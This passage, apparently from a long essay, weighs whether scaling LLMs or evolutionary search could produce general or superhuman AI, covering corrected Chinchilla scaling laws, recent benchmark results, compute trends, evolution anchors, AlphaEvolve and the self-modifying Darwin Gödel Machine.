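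The 2022 values, now of historical interest, were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was built on this work, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those numbers, the size term is about 0.08 and the data term about 0.16, which gives a loss of 1.94. Halving the size term takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters. Chinchilla would have needed roughly 540 billion, which would have reduced its total loss by only 2%. Halving the data term takes about 11.9 times as much text. Since training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, halving both terms takes about 91 times as much computation.

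Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used their results mainly to decide how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger network and more text. They concluded that the two should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A law that OpenAI published in 2020 had implied using larger models and less text. For one compute budget, the predicted best size was 4.7 billion parameters under OpenAI's law and 2.9 billion under DeepMind's analysis. DeepMind trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one did better.

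### What later researchers corrected

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's results from the positions and colours of points in a chart, then refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and the published paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the billions. With the corrected exponents, halving both terms takes a little under 50 times as much computation, rather than 91 times.

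The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which also removes a contradiction in the original paper. The original formula implied that developers should use about 70, although DeepMind's two other methods pointed to 20 and Chinchilla itself used 20. DeepMind had also stated one result with a precision that would have required some 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a separate reconstruction, which found an uncertainty more than forty times as wide but did not change the main finding. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, showed that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the ratio stays near 20 whichever counts one uses.

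Predictions far beyond the data are much less secure. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for every version of the formula that matched four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these versions to 300 times the largest budget in each set, the predicted computation needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions for larger models get worse as the gap in computation widens. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in DeepMind's most popular method for estimating the exponents. A company can therefore use a scaling law to plan its next model, but the law is a poor guide to what several hundred times as much computation would achieve.

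A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is not always the best choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect millions of users often train a smaller model on far more text because it will be cheaper to run.

### Why a lower loss does not predict abilities

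DeepMind's Chinchilla had a lower loss than the company's older and larger Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts. On a test covering 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla did better on most but worse on four, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% against Gopher's 37%. Each subject has few questions, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. Still, the loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, most of which are unrelated to mathematics, so it can fall without the model getting better at mathematics.

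Abilities can also change much faster than the loss. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task about 12% of the time, while one that is right 99% of the time finishes it about 82% of the time. On a graph, steady improvement at each step might look like an ability that appeared suddenly. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo showed that many apparent jumps in ability disappear if researchers score the answers more finely.

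Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, collected existing results and found a simple trend between loss and task performance in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), though, cites evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, even if their designs differ. But companies keep changing their data and now do a great deal of training after pretraining, so people have to test a model to know what it can do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training can substantially change a model's performance with no extra computation in pretraining.

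### The latest results

Four widely watched measurements have all risen quickly.

| Measurement | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 214 minutes (GPT-5, released August 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
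| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, spring 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's context management | No earlier result | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into an index whose units have no meaning of their own. GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch gives Astra, the newest model, a score of 167. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The increase from GPT-5 to Astra fits that rate, so the index shows no slowdown.

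METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. Its curve for a model's probability of success is equivalent to

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, k determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, P is one half. A horizon of 16 hours therefore doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours. It means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person that long.

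METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that the horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models, including the one for GPT-5 in the table, by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since estimated doubling times of about four months. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The latest figure therefore reflects the limit of the test and can't show whether growth has continued at the same rate.

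FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and in June 2026 issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems instead of 50, so the two scores in the table are not strictly comparable. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Astra had since solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and that Epoch had declared the test exhausted.

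In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to work out the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), ARC Prize reports Astra's scores in two set-ups. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which uses the same surrounding software for every company's model and which ARC Prize treats as the fair comparison. The other set-up adds features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game, and these raised the score to 99.9%. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

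How researchers interpret such results depends partly on their view of intelligence. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes researchers who regard intelligence as one general capacity from those who regard it as many separate ones. The first group can read a rising index as progress towards AGI, while the second sees a series of improvements on particular tests. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) takes a view closer to the second and lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, from fields including law and economics, which no single test covers. Bakshi is right that no test covers everything people can do, but when one system improves on research mathematics, long software tasks and unfamiliar games within about a year, it becomes harder to believe that the improvements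 are unrelated.

### Which doubts the results have overtaken

Predictions that AI would fail at a particular task have held up poorly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, and every measurement in the table comes from models released since. When Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao thought its hardest problems would resist AI for at least several years. Tier 4, an even harder set that Epoch added later, resisted AI for fourteen months. In spring 2026, scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 seemed good evidence that LLMs couldn't explore an unfamiliar situation, but by September LLMs' scores no longer supported that conclusion.

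Benjamin Riley's prediction that AI will only ever recombine what people have already put into words also looks doubtful. Genewein and colleagues list results from recent systems, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, faster ways to multiply matrices, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. OpenAI warns that some of its mathematical results could contain errors because nobody has formally checked them yet, but the ones that are correct were not in the training text. Riley could reply that a new proof only recombines known concepts, but so do most proofs by human mathematicians.

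The results have not refuted everyone who doubted scaling. Some critics said only that pretraining on more text would not be enough, and companies have since added a great deal to pretraining. Marcus, for instance, wanted neural networks combined with systems that manipulate symbols, and many of today's models use a code interpreter, which is such a system.

### What produced the improvement

Genewein and colleagues divide the growth in effective compute into three factors. Each year, the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Their product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for about 45% of the growth, higher spending for 38% and better hardware for 17%. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would still grow by a factor of about 4.5 a year.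 The estimates are rough, and the factors aren't independent, since researchers need a lot of computation to find and test better algorithms.

At ten times a year, the 50-fold increase that halves both terms of the corrected scaling law would take about 20 months. Without growth in spending it would take a little over two and a half years. (Both figures assume that the law holds far beyond the models researchers fitted it to.)

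Better training can sometimes outweigh more computation. Epoch estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less computation to train than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. For GPT-5, OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning after pretraining.

The clearest public example of what reinforcement learning can do comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 described training a model on problems with checkable answers. The pretrained network solved 15.6% of the problems on the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school students. Reinforcement learning raised this to 71.0%. When the trained model attempted each problem many times and gave its most common answer, the score rose to 86.7%. Both gains started from the same pretrained network and came from further training followed by extra computation while answering.

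Later that year Yang Yue and colleagues found that pretrained networks given hundreds of attempts at each problem could solve at least as many problems as versions trained further with reinforcement learning. In the models they tested, reinforcement learning seemed mainly to make existing abilities reliable. That may no longer be true now that companies use far more reinforcement learning, but the result suggests that much of the models' ability came from pretraining.

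The ARC-AGI-3 scores also show the effect of the surrounding software alone, because the same model scored 37 points higher with better context management. Engineers have raised performance with more computation, better algorithms, reinforcement learning, repeated attempts and tools. They had to understand learning systems well to do this, but they found most of these methods by experimenting on machines, and few depended on new discoveries about how people think.

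### Uneven and unreliable performance

Tenenbaum argues that scaling produces the wrong mix of abilities. In December 2024 OpenAI's o1 matched the top 0.1% of American high-school students on the AIME but couldn't play noughts and crosses properly. A year later GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME but less than 75% on a mathematics contest for third and fourth graders (about nine years old), which a person with a perfect AIME score would find trivial.

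OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2, so that model's score on the children's contest can't show how a current model would do. But the newest results contain a similar contrast. In the month that Astra solved nearly all the Tier 4 problems, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up on games that people can solve without training. It scored higher with OpenAI's software, so the contrast matters less to anyone who only wants a useful product. The contrast still counts against the idea that these models have acquired human-like intelligence, because people don't need special software to keep track of a game.

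Unevenness also matters because a superintelligence would have to exceed people in nearly all domains. If developers have to repair each weakness separately, there may always be another. But the weaknesses critics cite have tended to disappear within a year or two, and a superintelligence could still have a few.

A long time horizon does not make a model reliable, because METR's headline figure describes tasks on which a model fails half the time. If a project consisted of ten such tasks and success on each were independent, the model would complete them all without help about once in a thousand attempts. The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. In METR's first estimates for GPT-5, it was 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only about 25 minutes at 80%. Newer models have longer horizons at both levels, but Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half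 of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully had needed a person to step in.

### Data and cost

DeepMind originally estimated that a model with one trillion parameters should train on about 26 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 290 trillion. The larger model would need almost all the usable public text that people have written, which Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 at roughly 300 trillion tokens. They also estimated that developers would exhaust this text between 2026 and 2032.

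Genewein and colleagues think this shortage may slow progress without stopping it. A model's quality can decline if it trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output. But a developer can have the model search for a better answer than it would normally give, check the answer, and train the next model on it. AlphaZero improved in a similar way, by learning from the moves its search recommended. The method works best where a program can check the result, which may help explain why models have improved so fast at mathematics and software.

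Progress is getting more expensive because, under the scaling law, each further reduction in loss takes far more calculations than the last as the loss approaches its floor. Lu (2026) points out in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that the law describes the number of calculations a model needs, while companies pay for electricity and machines. The energy required is the number of calculations divided by the number performed per joule, so energy use will rise steeply unless efficiency keeps doubling.

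Efficiency has improved quickly so far. Lu cites an estimate that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 on one academic test fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. A given level of ability soon becomes cheap, even though each new level costs more to reach. People still learn from far less text and use far less energy than models do, but this doesn't prove that companies will run out of money before they reach their goal.

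### Whether scaled systems could find the missing theory

Perhaps scaling only has to produce a machine that can do the remaining science. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: more scaling, a new paradigm, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI. These pathways can reinforce one another. For example, if a scaled-up system helped discover a new paradigm, it would supply the theory its makers lacked.

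In theory, the scaling pathway could by itself bring AI much closer to superintelligence. AIXI, the mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, combines a universal predictor with a planner. A network that learns to predict an enormous variety of data is a rough, practical approximation of that predictor, and it gets closer as the network and the data grow. Developers then add planning through reinforcement learning and search. Genewein and colleagues consider this argument suggestive but incomplete. It concerns what is possible in the limit, not how much computation a superintelligence would take.

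If scaling reaches a ceiling, researchers will probably look harder for alternatives, such as networks with explicit world models or machines that learn from much less data. Nobody can forecast such discoveries from past trends or be sure who or what would make them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people revised, splits the dispute over scaling into two questions: whether more computation and data will keep producing gains, and whether those gains lead to general intelligence. In the strongest version of the sceptical view, current designs can neither reach AGI nor "invent the architectures that would". If that view is right, people would have to make the conceptual breakthrough themselves, which would require some form of human understanding.

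Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence would come from models that cost at least $10 billion to train. If those models handled truly unfamiliar tasks, causal reasoning and long chains of steps, the case for scaling would be much stronger. The September 2026 results point in that direction. But the format of ARC-AGI-3 had been public since March, so developers could have trained their models on similar games, and succeeding at a new game falls far short of inventing a new kind of learning machine.

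Genewein and colleagues raise a related worry, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mainly from human writing, in which people have already formed the concepts. Genewein and colleagues consider it highly improbable that a modern LLM trained on just as much text, all of it written before Newton, would arrive at general relativity, since it would lack even calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. Nobody can run this experiment, because far too little text survives from that period. But the network that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained to predict orbits is a small example of the same failure, since it never found Newton's law.

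The missing theory of intelligence might require new concepts. Mathematicians can prove a great deal with existing ones, so new proofs by AI systems don't settle whether those systems could develop the theory. An AI system might also form new concepts by doing experiments instead of reading, much as AlphaZero developed its own style of play from the rules alone. Experiments on software can run very fast, but experiments on brains, children or new chips are slower and would delay a machine as much as a person.

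Anthropic and OpenAI say that AI does a growing share of their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days while people set the priorities.

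These figures come from companies with an interest in impressing investors, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. They also don't translate directly into speed. If the work Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic's research would go about 35% faster. That is a substantial gain, but the research would still take most of the time it takes now.

People who use AI can misjudge how much it helps. Sarma and colleagues describe a controlled trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now obsolete, so the trial is mainly useful as evidence that self-reports can be unreliable.

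In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. This is thin evidence, since there were only two cases and Anthropic has since improved on the model. Still, it suggests that the agents were weakest at judging what their results were worth, which is the skill someone looking for a new theory of intelligence needs most.

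More copies might make up for some of the weakness. Economists estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A company with an artificial researcher could run 20 times as many copies of it within weeks. But identical copies would share blind spots, and someone or something would still have to tell good ideas from bad ones. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and they think self-improvement could stall or go wrong if the tests don't improve as fast as the systems.

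If scaled-up systems did find the missing theory of intelligence, the scaling and understanding routes would combine. Engineers would have built those systems without the theory, and someone would then use it to build a superintelligence. But the systems might equally improve their successors the way their makers improved them, by training many versions and keeping whatever worked, and never produce a theory that anyone could read.

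## Evidence from evolution and evolutionary computing

Humans also evolved, roughly, through a process of trying many versions and keeping whatever worked. Natural selection favoured organisms that left more descendants, and after about four billion years some of those descendants could do physics. General intelligence can therefore arise without anyone understanding language or cognition, so such understanding is not necessary in principle. It could still be necessary in practice, because engineers do not have billions of years or a planet full of animals to experiment on.

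### Two versions of the argument

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), a proposal for producing AI automatically, calls this kind of search "the only approach that we are certain can work," because it has already worked. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that such remarks can support two different arguments.

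Evolution is the basis for two arguments that engineers could build a mind. The first is that if a blind process found a workable design for a mind, such designs can't be extremely hard to find, so engineers will probably find one too, by some method. The second is that computers will become fast enough to repeat natural selection's search, so engineers could get a similar result by running it. Only the second argument gives a way to build a mind without understanding one. The first is compatible with building a mind from a scientific understanding of how minds work, since people learned to fly partly by studying lift.

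Both arguments apply only up to human-level intelligence, because nature has not produced a superintelligence. They also depend on human intelligence having evolved without extraordinary luck.

### Whether intelligence can arise only through evolution

Evolution's success in producing intelligence can't show that every other method fails. Neither Clune nor Shulman and Bostrom make the much stronger claim that intelligence can arise only through evolution. If that claim were true, both the understanding route and the scaling route would fail. Shulman and Bostrom write that running an evolutionary algorithm may be neither the only way to produce intelligence nor the easiest. Clune thinks that people who design AI by hand could succeed first.

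The online essay *Limits to Learning* argues that AI, like people, can gain new knowledge only by trial and error, usually as part of a large group that copies its most successful members. The plausibility of this claim depends on how broadly one defines "evolution". If evolution includes every process of trying things and keeping what works, it includes most engineering and the training of an LLM, so the claim rules out very little. If evolution requires a population of competing individuals that reproduce with variation, AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample in one domain, because it became superhuman at Go mainly through repeated adjustments to a single network.

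### Why human existence is weak evidence

Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, every species able to wonder about its origins will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. People could not have found themselves on a planet where intelligence failed to evolve, so their existence may be almost no evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

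The strength of this evidence depends on an unsettled dispute in philosophy, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people and puts them in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people and puts them in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows these rules discovers that they are in room 7.

Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of their group of observers. If the coin lands heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it lands tails, only 1% are, so the person in room 7 should consider heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's own existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails produces 100 times as many people, which cancels the first effect, so heads and tails are equally likely.

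The self-indication assumption saves the argument from evolution because it favors hypotheses with more observers, and a universe in which intelligence evolves easily contains far more of them. But this defense seems too easy, because the same assumption would make anyone who gave even the slightest chance to there being infinitely many observers like themselves completely certain that there are. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that people exist does not help the argument, which needs evidence that the selection effect can't distort.

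### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

Observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but they are not guaranteed to find it in distant lineages such as that of octopuses. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from those of people about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without being trained to, and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from those of people about 100 million years ago, use tools and seem to have a sense of number.

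Biologists call such repeated inventions convergent evolution. Shulman and Bostrom use them to argue that getting from a simple nervous system to complex learning can't be extraordinarily difficult. They also list several reasons for caution. An octopus's brain may work in a way that could never develop into a human one, just as a chess program can't develop into a general thinker. All these animals also inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and the evolution of neurons may have required enormous luck. No other animal has reached human-level intelligence, although the first species to do so might well prevent others from following.

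The timing of human evolution is another clue. The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that people appeared fairly late in the period during which the Earth can support life. There is no obvious reason why evolving a mind should take about as long as the Sun takes to make a planet uninhabitable. If it usually took much less time, people would probably have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, and that it happened in time on Earth by luck.

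The same reasoning limits how many separate pieces of luck there could have been. Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps in order, each of which would normally take longer than the whole habitable period T. Among the rare planets that complete all the steps in that period, the share that have finished by time t is

(t/T)ⁿ.

If T is 5.5 billion years and t is 4.4 billion, seven hard steps would have a 0.8⁷, or 21%, chance of being completed this early, while thirty would have about a 0.1% chance. Humans evolved with roughly a billion years left, so there were probably only a few hard steps. The model also implies that at most one of them happened in the six million years since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. But the model limits only the number of hard steps, and a single one could still be arbitrarily improbable.

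Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. They propose that the early Earth was unsuitable for complex cells and animals, and that each stage followed fairly quickly once the environment allowed it. If they are right, much of the delay is not evidence of how difficult it is to design a mind, because building one on a computer doesn't depend on changes to a planet's surface.

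The selection effect therefore weakens the argument from difficulty but does not refute it. The abilities of LLMs now also provide better evidence about how hard it is to build intelligent systems. The selection effect does not distort this evidence, because people would have been around to observe AI research fail as well as succeed.

### The computation needed to repeat evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her reference points, the evolution anchor, is the computation that the nervous systems of all animals have performed since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her calculation:

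10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations.

The typical animal here is a nematode, a tiny worm with a few hundred neurons. The multiplication is right, although the billion years that Ahuja and Schmidt mention is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a look back at the forecast, gives the figure as 10⁴⁵, which doesn't match the numbers Cotra multiplied.

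Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate in 2012, based on 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. A computer that repeated a billion years of their activity in a single year would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, which comes to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ in total. (The lower end seems about a thousand times too low. The cheapest neuron models they describe need about one operation per second, which would make the minimum total about 3 × 10⁴¹.)

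The largest published estimate for training a single model is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so Cotra's figure is 2 × 10¹⁴ times as large. If training computation grew fivefold a year, closing that gap would take about 20 years. At the fourfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues report for the past decade, it would take about 24 years.

Neither rate could last that long, because most of the growth comes from spending. If spending kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year for 24 years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost thousands of times what the world now produces in a year. If spending stayed constant and hardware improved by a factor of 1.5 a year, closing the gap would take about 80 years. Repeating evolution by brute force is therefore not a realistic plan if Cotra's figure is roughly right.

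That figure could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The table gives some of the alternatives that Ahuja and Schmidt collected or calculated.

| Change to the calculation | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| Cotra's original estimate | 10⁴¹ |
| Add a fairly simple simulated environment | Still about 10⁴¹ |
| Simulate the whole Earth down to its molecules | 10⁶⁰ |
| Convert the sunlight the Earth received into computation at the limit set by physics | 10⁴⁵ |
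| Convert it at the efficiency of a human brain | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Convert it at the efficiency of a human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Allow for the possibility that the Earth was lucky | Up to 10⁴⁷ |

The environment matters because neurons need something to respond to. Nature already had a detailed world, and, as *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* points out, natural selection is a physical process that doesn't have to run inside a machine. In Cotra's calculation, all the neurons together perform 10²⁵ operations a second. Adding 40% for the environment would provide about eight billion operations a second for every square metre of the Earth's surface. Shared among 10²¹ worms, that is only 4,000 each, less than the calculation allows for a worm's own neurons.

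In other respects, the estimate is too high. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Much of it acted on other traits, such as immune systems, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. An engineer could test directly for the abilities that matter and make the tests gradually harder. Shulman and Bostrom say this could reduce the computation required by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they know of no good way to tell which. A reduction of 10 orders of magnitude would lower the requirement to 10³¹ operations, which fourfold annual growth in computation would reach in about seven years.

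The best way to reduce the computation needed may be to abandon evolution. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the best use we know of for a given amount of computing power is to train one big model rather than millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs. Cotra treated the evolution anchor mainly as a rough upper limit and gave it a weight of only 10%. Her overall forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks late to many forecasters. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, it looks late mainly because she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while the real figure was closer to 200%. Those gains came from better ways to train networks, so they don't show that repeating evolution would now take less computation.

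### AI-generating algorithms

Clune wants to keep what made evolution work but use less computation than evolution did. He contrasts his proposal with the "manual" approach, in which researchers discover the parts of intelligence one at a time and then combine them. He lists dozens of candidate parts, such as attention, memory and planning. Combining them would be hard because a part that works well with some others may fail with the rest, and because few research groups would work for years on a single enormous machine.

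An AI-generating algorithm would find the parts by itself. Clune thinks it would need to do the following:

1. Search for the designs of networks, rather than have people draw them up.
2. Search for the learning algorithms that the networks use.
3. Invent a stream of tasks and environments that teach something new at each stage.

Research on the first two was well under way in 2019. A search program had already designed the network with the best published score on ImageNet, which people had spent years trying to master. Clune considered the third the hardest and least understood. His group's first attempt, POET, generated obstacle courses for simulated walking robots and moved successful walkers from one course to another. Its walkers solved some courses that the same learning method couldn't solve by training on them directly, apparently because skills learned on unrelated courses helped.

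Researchers following the proposal would have to understand which features of natural evolution made it creative and which they could leave out, but they wouldn't need a theory of language or cognition. Clune expects such an algorithm to produce a machine whose workings nobody understands. He thinks scientists could then take it apart, and that comparing several very different artificial minds might show them what every mind needs.

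Clune thought his approach was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, although he was very unsure. Today's LLMs fit neither description well. People designed their architecture using several of the parts on his list, but the designs are fairly simple, and the models learned most of their abilities from human writing. Clune paid little attention to the possibility that existing human knowledge could replace most of the search.

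### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses evolution to improve computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describe the process.

1. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which scores any proposed solution.
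2. The system selects some of the better programs it has found so far and shows them to an LLM.
3. The LLM suggests changes to the code, which play the part of mutations.
4. The system runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
5. The best working programs join the collection, and the cycle starts again. The system also preserves some variety, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else.

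DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method applied twice. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

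People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months learning how to set up problems so that AlphaEvolve would find valid solutions. They needed a precise test of what counted as a good solution, though they didn't need to know what it would look like. In Marr's terms, they had to understand the problem at the computational level. Nobody has a test for general intelligence that is both thorough and quick enough to run millions of times.

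AlphaEvolve also doesn't show what evolution can do alone, because an LLM proposes its mutations. Random changes usually break a program, but an LLM has learned from a vast amount of human code which changes are likely to make sense. An earlier Google experiment, AutoML-Zero, is better evidence about evolution without such help. In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues started with empty programs and used evolution to build learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. The search rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation. That is impressive with so little guidance, but the tasks were tiny, and researchers had known the method for decades.

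### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people want to use, while the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the program doing the improving. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for an AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

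The system starts with one coding agent, an LLM with a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads records of its own attempts at programming problems, proposes an improvement to its own code and writes it. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Even poor performers can be picked, because a feature that is useless now may become valuable after later changes.

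After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and ways to review their own work. Progress was slower when Zhang and colleagues prevented the agents from improving the code they used to make changes, or made each new agent build on the latest one instead of the archive.

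In February 2026 OpenAI reported serious faults in the version of SWE-bench that Zhang and colleagues used, and found that the training data of leading models included some of its problems. The absolute scores therefore mean little. The improvement is more informative, because the LLM stayed the same and only the surrounding code changed.

For the same reason, the experiment was a limited form of self-improvement. The agents never changed the weights of the LLM, which supplied nearly all their knowledge of programming, and they couldn't change the rules for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the LLM to future work because it would take a lot of computation.

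Later systems relax some of these limits or change the method of selection. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates an agent's promise from its whole branch of the family tree, because a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and has improved its performance in more than one field. All these systems depend on LLMs, so they are better evidence for adding evolution to the scaling route than for replacing that route.

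### What the genome can specify

Evolution can also support the case for building superintelligence from a scientific understanding of cognition, because natural selection gave brains some innate structure. A foal can walk within hours of its birth, and human babies seem surprised when one solid object appears to pass through another. If scientists could discover what selection built into the brain, engineers could start from that structure instead of repeating the evolutionary search that produced it.

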